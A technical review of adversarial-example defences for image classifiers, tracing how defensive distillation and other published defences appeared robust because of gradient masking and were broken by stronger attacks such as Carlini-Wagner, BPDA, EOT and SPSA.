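A ranking of defences also depends on the budget and the norm. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a series of L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first in L∞ was in the bottom half in each of the other three norms.

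They score a defence by the area under its curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust defence on each image. This avoids choosing a single budget but gives small and large budgets equal weight. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

To save computation, they also propose rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries could only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper limit, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new one's, reversing their order. The risk is greatest for defences that mask their gradients, since every attack in the pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully.

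## Defensive distillation: attacks that failed because the gradient was zero

Gradient masking distorted both measures for one of the first defences that looked convincing. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a training method called defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of the paper's attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had an attack that succeeded on every image they tried.

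### The defence in four steps

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, usually to save computation. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size. Their method depends on a temperature T, which divides the logits z before the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. The defence works as follows:

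1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities for each image.
3. Train a second network of the same design, again at that temperature, with those probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities carry more information than a plain label. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on such labels to fit individual images less tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain after step 4, but called this an intuition needing more analysis. The defence had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51%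 to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Step 4 cannot make the network more robust, though, so any real gain has to come from the first three steps. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the second network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100, and it has the same fooling images at the same distances. Only the probabilities and their gradients change.

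### The saliency-map attack

The attack in this test came from an earlier paper by the same group, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It tries to reach a chosen wrong label by changing as few pixels as possible, so it measures distance in L0. It first computes how fast each class's output changes with each pixel. For every pair of pixels, it then adds up two numbers:

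- α, the effect of raising both pixels on the chosen class
- β, their effect on all the other classes together

A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative. The attack picks the qualifying pair with the largest −α · β, sets both pixels to full intensity, and repeats the process on the new image. It stops when the network gives the chosen label or the number of changes reaches a limit.

The attack uses pairs because few single pixels have both a positive effect on the chosen class and a negative effect on the others. In an example from the paper, one pixel has effects of 5 on the chosen class and 0.1 on the others, and another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their combined effects are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair does. On an undefended LeNet, the attack reached the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

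To test distillation, Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, for 900 targets per dataset. They stopped an attempt once it had changed more than 112 input features, because people might notice larger changes. A feature is one number in the input, so an MNIST digit has 784 and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The table gives the share of targets reached.

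| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST at T = 100, the attack reached 4 of the 900 targets.

### An average close to its own limit

The second measure was the average share of features that the attack had to change, using the easiest of the nine wrong labels for each of the 10,000 test images. It rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. (Those are the figures in the paper's summary of results. The detailed section has 13.79% and 2.56%.)

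Most attempts on the distilled networks failed, so the average percentage of features changed depends on how Papernot and colleagues treated the failures. They don't say, even in the section that defines the measure. The MNIST average was 14.08%, just below the limit of 112 of 784 features, or 14.3%. They most likely counted each failed attempt as the number of features it had changed when it stopped. An average over successes alone could be that high only if nearly every success had changed almost the maximum number of features.

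If failures did count this way, the average works like the area under the curve in the previous section and is still a valid upper bound, but it isn't separate evidence of robustness. When almost every attempt fails, the average is near the limit regardless of where the fooling images are, so the ninefold rise on MNIST mostly reflects the fall in the success rate.

A second attack seemed to confirm the result. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack fooled the undefended network on 88.03% of the images, but it fooled the network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%. But both attacks rely on the network's gradients, so a single problem with those gradients could make both fail.

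The original paper contained a sign of that fault. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues were computing with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent nonzero values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, but they took the small gradients as evidence of a smoother network.

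### How the gradient became zero

Carlini and Wagner traced the zero gradients to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network has to make them about T times larger to give the correct class a high probability. Setting T to 1 at test time removes the division but leaves the logits large. The L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

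Two classes are enough to follow the effect. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇L = p(wrong) · ∇( z(wrong) − z(correct) )

Suppose the correct class's logit in an ordinary network is 4 higher than the wrong class's. The wrong class then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 0.018, which makes the gradient smaller but doesn't change its direction. In a network distilled at T = 100, the lead would be about 400. At T = 1, the probability of the wrong class is then about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores zero and the gradient is zero for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method returns the original image, and PGD stays at its starting point.

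Distillation does not move the fooling image further from the original. Suppose the top label leads the runner-up by 4 in the ordinary network, and moving one unit in some direction lowers that lead by 2. The label then changes after two units. In the distilled network the lead is 400 and the same move lowers it by 200, so the label also changes after two units.

Rounding removes part of the gradient well before the lead reaches 400. With a lead of 20, the wrong class has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which the computer can store, but the correct class has a probability of 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1. Software usually multiplies the gradient of the correct class's logit by that probability minus 1, so this part of the gradient becomes zero. The attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong class's logit, but not to lower the correct class's.

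The published saliency-map attack used logits, which would have avoided the rounding, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to probabilities for the distilled networks. The logit version also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack treating a change in any logit as equally important. For example, it rejects a pair of pixels that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the pair also raises a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −85, even though the second change doesn't affect the label. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logit changes by 100 wouldn't alter which pairs qualify or which one the attack selects, so distillation must also change the logits relative to each other.

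Carlini and Wagner (2016) first replied to the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, where they repaired the saliency-map attack with a few small changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product of α and β with a difference, and picked one pixel at a time. At T = 100 on MNIST, the repaired attack reached the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had made the changes with distilled networks in mind, so this difference doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

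### An attack that uses the logits

Their longer paper went further and took the softmax out of the search. The L2 version, now usually called the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for an image x′ with a chosen label t by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − zₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the gap by which class t trails the leading class, and is zero once t has caught up. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack sets each one to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can be any real number. It finds a suitable c by binary search and starts from several random points to reduce the chance of getting stuck.

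The gradient of f is the difference between the gradients of two logits. It is not multiplied by a probability, so high confidence cannot shrink it to zero. This also helps on undefended networks. When Carlini and Wagner used cross-entropy as the objective, its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest fooling image. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, when the attack should be reducing the distance.

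They trained distilled networks at T = 100 and ran this attack, along with versions for L0 and L∞. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances for a randomly chosen wrong label.

| | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

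Because no attack failed, these averages include even the hard images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. Still, the average L2 distance rose by 25% on MNIST and by 82% on CIFAR-10, and the second increase isn't negligible. It is small in absolute terms, though, raising the typical change in a colour value from 1.5 to 2.8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

Some of the rise may come from the attack doing slightly worse on distilled networks. It could also be a chance difference between two training runs, or a real benefit of the softer labels.

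On MNIST, at least, the high temperature doesn't seem to be responsible. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average L2 distance from the original images to the fooling images. On the same networks, the saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. This experiment covered only MNIST, so the larger rise on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

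### Fooling images made on another network

An attacker can also avoid the defended network's gradients. An image that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. Carlini and Wagner expected an image to transfer more reliably if the first network misclassified it by a wide margin, and they used κ to set that margin.

They first tried this with two undefended MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was a distilled one, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network therefore has fooling images that the earlier attacks missed because its gradients were zero. Transfer is a poorer guide to how small a change can fool the network, because a larger κ requires a larger change to the image. The higher κ may be another sign of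 a small real gain from distillation, or it may only mean that the two networks were less alike.

Papernot and McDaniel, who helped invent the defence, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it by transfer and that it had masked the gradients. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The second network then learns to put uncertain images into an extra "outlier" class.

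On MNIST, the revised network had 97.28% accuracy, compared with 98.41% without the defence. It correctly classified or flagged a large fraction of the images from the gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks when the L2 change was below 4. Transferred images fooled it about as often as images from direct attacks, as one would expect if the gradients were no longer masked. An attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

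### The failure that rescaling did not fix

Dividing the logits by T should restore the gradient for any gradient-based attack. But Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against the fast gradient sign method after this change, and write, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon."

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that much depends on which label the loss uses. The usual form of the attack raises the loss for the correct label. That gradient contains p(wrong), so distillation removes it. The targeted form lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead, and with two classes its gradient is

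∇L(wrong) = p(correct) · ∇( z(correct) − z(wrong) )

When a network is confident, p(correct) is close to 1, so the gradient of the targeted attack's loss stays near its full size. Katzir and Elovici report that even a one-step targeted attack gets past defensive distillation, and they prove that the defence is effective against untargeted attacks but unsuitable against targeted ones.

This explains many of the failures on distilled networks, but not the puzzle. Carlini and Wagner already used the targeted form, and after rescaling either form should work. Their software may explain why the targeted attack failed before rescaling. If it computed the softmax first, it would get a probability of zero for the wrong class and then have to take the logarithm of zero. Combining the two steps avoids this problem. Some failures after rescaling may be due to the weakness of the attack, which had missed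 most of its random targets even on the undefended MNIST network.

Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because training needs the same gradients. Their argument applies to defences that remove the gradient, but a defence can also leave the gradient alone and push the fooling images further from the originals. Adversarial training tries to do this by training the network on fooling images.

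### The same problem without a defence

Ordinary training can also make a network this confident, because it keeps lowering the loss, and one way to do that is to increase the parameters and, with them, the logits. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) looked for this effect in networks trained without a defense.

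One was a small CIFAR-10 network trained without any penalty on large parameters. Under the fast gradient sign method, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it had a robust accuracy of 14.04%. Lee and Chandrakasan compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed:

| Average | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original image | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Size of the gradient (L2) | 2.07 | 0.034 |
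| Lead of the top logit | 7.2 | 18.7 |

The attack failed on images where the loss was already close to zero. Repairing the gradient shows that the attack was at fault. The table alone doesn't show this, because a large lead for the top class could also mean that an image is harder to fool. Dividing the logits by 10 lowered robust accuracy to 3.51%, and leaving the logits alone but aiming the loss at the second most likely class lowered it to 3.08%. The second repair works, as targeted attacks on distillation do, because the loss for a wrong label is large when the network is confident. Even adversarial images transferred from a separately trained network did slightly better than the unrepaired attack, lowering robust accuracy to 13.22%.

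The problem also affected PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan tested eight undefended networks on three datasets with a budget of 4/255, and gave ordinary PGD as many attempts as the repaired version. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 6.26% under ordinary PGD and 0.10% under the repaired version. Penalising large parameters during training reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Attack failures can lead to wrong conclusions about what makes networks robust. Earlier studies had reported that wider networks, with more units per layer, resist attacks better. Using PGD at an L2 budget of 1, Lee and Chandrakasan found that robust accuracy was 10.14 points higher for a network 16 times as wide as another. After they corrected for near-zero loss, and for a smaller error from the kinks in functions such as ReLU, the difference was 0.41 points. Nearly all of the wider network's apparent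 advantage came from the attack failing on it more often.

By contrast, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against PGD, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, fell only from 65.58% to 64.82% after all the corrections. The network's resistance didn't depend on this fault, although another attack might still lower the figure.

Dividing the logits by a fixed number is a crude fix, because the top class's lead differs from image to image. Dividing by 100 left the small CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 4.51%, compared with 3.51% for dividing by 10. Too large a divisor makes the wrong classes almost equally likely, so the gradient no longer points mainly towards the one that is easiest to reach. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead rescales the logits for each image at each step, so that the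 top class always leads by a set amount t. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, a value chosen by experiment.

Yu and colleagues choose t to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. With two classes, that part is proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. The older choice of t = 1 gives 97% of the peak, so most of the benefit comes from rescaling each image separately. With t = 1, leads of 400 and 4 both become about 1, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.27. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using their loss were stronger than attacks using cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner objective or the earlier version with t = 1.

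## Published defences re-attacked by specialists and by AI agents

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked whether defensive distillation was an isolated mistake by re-attacking a year's defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two that came with proofs and one that was claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. Seven of the remaining nine owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

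### Three causes of masking

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone built a defence. They found three causes.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong because of numerical errors or a step without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where the row changes abruptly and no gradient exists.

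Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount before classifying it, the attacker computes each gradient at one random size, and a step that helps the attack at that size may not help at the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The chain rule multiplies one factor for every layer, so a hundred layers that each shrink the gradient by 10% leave 0.003% of it, and a hundred that each enlarge it by 10% multiply it by almost 14,000. Defences that run a neural network many times to clean up one image have this problem. (Distillation also made gradients vanish, but through large logits in a network of ordinary depth.)

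### A stand-in on the backward pass

Attackers overcome shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If layer fⁱ of a network has no useful gradient, the attacker picks a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x). The attacker still uses fⁱ to compute the network's output, but uses the derivative of g to compute the gradient.

Many defences clean the image with a preprocessing step p and then pass it to an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning should change the image only a little, so p(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximation is then

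∇ₓ f(p(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at p(x)

In a one-pixel example, a step p rounds the pixel value x to the nearest quarter, and the correct class leads by 2.5 − 4·p(x). At x = 0.5 the lead is 0.5. Small changes to x don't change the rounded value there, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the pixel. If the attack replaces p with the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient of the lead is −4, so the attack raises x. At x = 0.63 the rounded value is 0.75, the lead is −0.5 and the image is misclassified.

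The forward pass used the real rounding throughout, so this image fools the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, and did not work at all on one defence. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps.

### Averaging over the randomness

For randomised defences, the attack optimises the average output over all the random transformations t that the defence might apply. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k transformations gives an estimate:

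∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

This method, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), requires the attacker to know only how the defence draws its random numbers, not which ones it will draw. Averaging ten independent gradients cuts the random error to about a third, and ten were enough to attack one of the nine defences.

A randomised classifier can give the same image different labels on different runs, so a tester has to decide what counts as fooling it. Athalye and colleagues also report a strict count, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image on ten runs out of ten.

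### The nine defences

In this table, an L∞ budget of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 8/255. The L2 figures are per pixel, like the distortion Szegedy and colleagues reported.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
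| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | inventors' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 | attack failed on over 95% | 55% |
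| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | about 47% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Only the last two held, and both train the network on fooling images. The first of them is the method of Mądry's group, which chooses the parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ: the average over training images of max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The Mądry group's method uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum at every training step. Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of gradient masking in the resulting network and could not lower its accuracy below what the group had reported. They could not lower the reported accuracy of cascade adversarial training either, but that was only 16%, compared with over 70% for the Mądry group's method at the same perturbation budget.

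Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy from 47% to 30%. The encoding's inventors had trained the network on images from their own weak attack for encoded inputs, so it didn't learn to resist the stronger adversarial images that BPDA finds.

Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic based on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. Its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. When used to detect images altered to fool a network, it failed against an attack that was not designed to evade it. The detector accepted as normal 97% of the altered images that the network misclassified with high confidence, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

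Defense-GAN needed a third remedy, a change of variables. The defence has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture resembling a handwritten digit. It replaces each incoming image with the closest picture that G can make, and classifies that. Differentiating through this search gives useless gradients, so Athalye and colleagues searched over z itself, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · (a loss that falls as G(z) approaches a wrong label)

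Every candidate is already a picture that G can make, so a perfect replacement step would leave it unchanged. This attack always succeeded against the idealised defence, with changes about 1.4 times as large as on an undefended network. The real defence searches imperfectly and shifts the pictures slightly, so they no longer fool the classifier. Against this real defence, BPDA succeeded on 45% of images. Its failures on the other 55% may be due more to noise in the replacement step than to a lack of images that fool the classifier.

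### Input transformations in detail

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed removing the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. They tested five methods: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and image quilting.

Quilting rebuilds the image from a database of small patches taken from clean pictures. For each patch of the incoming image, it finds the K database patches with the closest pixel values and picks one of them at random. As Guo and colleagues reasoned, the rebuilt image contains only pixels that no attacker has modified, but the attacker's changes to the incoming image still affect which clean patches are picked.

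The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy when the L2 norm of the change was 1% of the image's L2 norm. Guo and colleagues' white-box attacks failed, which they attributed largely to randomness that an attacker cannot know in advance. Their successful attacks created images that fooled the undefended network and then passed them to the defended one.

Athalye and colleagues got past cropping with gradient averaging, and past colour reduction and JPEG with the identity stand-in. Quilting and gap-filling are both random and non-differentiable, so these needed both remedies. Against quilting, each step of the attack works like this:

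1. Quilt the current image several times, with fresh random choices each time.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at each quilted copy.
3. Average these gradients and apply the result to the unquilted image, as if quilting had changed nothing.
4. Project the image back inside the budget.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time, at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. (The paper gives this budget as 0.05 per pixel in one place and 0.005 in another. Only 0.005 fits a 1% change, since a typical pixel value is around 0.5.) All the earlier failures were therefore due to weaknesses in the attacks. The inventors replied that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, which is a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

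### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest masking. A tester knows beforehand how each result should come out if the attack works, and so can detect a broken attack without knowing where the fooling images are.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can reach any image that the one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck on the way.
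- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information and run the weaker attack. For thermometer encoding, images made on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the budget fails on some images, although a fooling image must then exist. Defense-GAN showed this sign, since an unlimited attack had succeeded on under 5% of images.
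- Random sampling within the budget finds fooling images that a gradient attack missed. If 100,000 random draws can hit one, fooling images must be fairly common nearby, and a working gradient should lead to them.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate. Every fooling image within the small budget is also within the large one, along with many more, so a flat curve means that the attack isn't using the extra room.

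Mądry's group had run all five checks on its own network. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. They point out that a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the expected signs, and so pass all five checks.

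### Robust, or only obscure

At about the same time, a group at DeepMind came to a similar conclusion by another route. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compare two quantities. The true adversarial risk is the expected loss when each image has the worst change within the budget. The surrogate risk is the expected loss when each image has the change that a particular attack found. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

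obscurity = true risk − surrogate risk

If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. It can't be negative, and nobody can compute it exactly, but a better attack gives a lower bound on it. If one attack leaves 75% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the first is at least 65 percentage points.

The definition also means that a tester has to judge whether a given attack would find a model's fooling images if they existed, rather than whether the model has any. This is often easier to judge because a non-differentiable step or a very long computation is visible in the code, while it is hard to tell from a model's design whether it has fooling images. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to pick several defences that they expected to be obscure and one, adversarial training, that they did not.

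To test their guesses, they needed an attack that works without gradients. They used a method from 1992 called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Let J(x) be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others, which is negative once the label is wrong. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry for each pixel value, each either +1 or −1.
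2. Compute J at x + hv and at x − hv, where h is a small fixed number.
3. Estimate the gradient as v · ( J(x + hv) − J(x − hv) ) / 2h.
4. Average the estimates from many vectors, take a step that lowers J, and project back inside the budget.

To see why this works, suppose J is linear, with slope aⱼ for pixel j. The fraction in step 3 is then the sum of all the aⱼvⱼ. Multiplying it by vᵢ gives aᵢ plus terms of the form aⱼvⱼvᵢ for the other pixels j. These terms are positive and negative equally often, so averaging leaves only aᵢ, the slope for pixel i. Because h isn't infinitely small, the method can also detect a change beyond a flat stretch, even though the exact gradient on that stretch is zero.

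When Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, attacking one image could take about 1.6 million evaluations of the network, because they used up to 100 steps, with 8,192 vectors per step and two evaluations per vector. PixelDefend is itself slow, so they tested it on only 100 images.

| Defence | Images and L∞ budget (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
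|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10%, with SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0%, with SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1%, with gradient averaging |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0%, with PGD |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51%, with SPSA |

PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 10% in this test, which used SPSA, and to 9% in the test by Athalye and colleagues, which used BPDA. Two very different attacks gave nearly the same result, so the higher figures for this defence were almost certainly artefacts.

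The denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to it. Its inventors' white-box test used adversarial images generated against the undefended network. Because the denoiser is differentiable, Uesato and colleagues could break it with an existing attack, PGD, run on the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD overall and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Combining the two attacks would therefore lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, and a weaker attack's failure can't add much to the evidence of robustness. But the result does count against the worry that training had made the loss too jagged for PGD to search effectively.

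### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then got past thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences using well-known techniques, even though the inventors of almost all of these defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves. They notified all thirteen teams of inventors, and twelve confirmed the results.

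One defence uses error-correcting codes. Each class gets a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and a separate network predicts each bit. The defence then chooses the class with the closest codeword. If any two codewords differ in at least five places, an attacker cannot change the chosen class by flipping two bits. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

The inventors also reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is too high to be correct. With that budget, an attacker can change every pixel to the middle value of 0.5, turning every photograph into the same grey square. The classifier must give all these squares the same label, which is right for only a tenth of the images in a balanced ten-class test. True robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 10%, and the attack must have missed images that fool the classifier for at least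 about 30% of the test set. The inventors had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

The problem was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, a softmax, and a second logarithm in the cross-entropy loss. This chain loses precision through rounding, as distillation did. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the difference between logits, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, restarted PGD five times for each, and kept any image that fooled the classifier during the search. This brought accuracy below 5%.

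"The Odds are Odd" is a detector, and it needed a completely different approach. It assumes that random noise disturbs a fooling image more than a normal one. Let y be the label that the network gives to image x, and let i be another class. The detector adds noise η many times and computes the average

E[ zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + ( z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) )

The first term is high when noise tends to change the label. The second term is class y's lead without noise. The detector rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class i.

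Standard attacks fail this test for opposite reasons. Suppose the detector's threshold is 3, and noise reduces a normal image's lead from 8 to 7, for a sum of −7 + 8 = 1. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its image might have a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 12, for a sum of −12 + 30 = 18. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just after the label changes, so its image might have a lead of 0.1, and noise might put the original class ahead by 5, for a sum of 5 + 0.1 = 5.1. The detector catches both. Its inventors had also combined PGD with averaging over the noise, but the resulting images still had too large a lead.

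Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took a normal image x* from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

The altered image x′ then has nearly the same logits as a normal image, so its lead is normal too. The detector caught 17% of these images, compared with the 71.4% its inventors had reported. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because avoiding false alarms required looser thresholds. When the attack matched the logits on average over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate for normal images.

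Some of the other breaks are simple enough to fit in a table. All of these figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Reported or reproduced accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | larger and more steps, then a second attack |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 24% | under 0.5% | aimed at the defence's own class centres |
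| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | averaged gradients rather than finished images |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | averaged gradients over random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors plus a classifier | 30% | 11% | one wrong label at a time |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors alone | 55% | 37% | one wrong label at a time |

Existing attack methods were enough to break the ensemble diversity defence. The original evaluation used ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size alone reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced accuracy to 7%, and an attack from Brendel's group that moves along the decision boundary reduced it to 0%.

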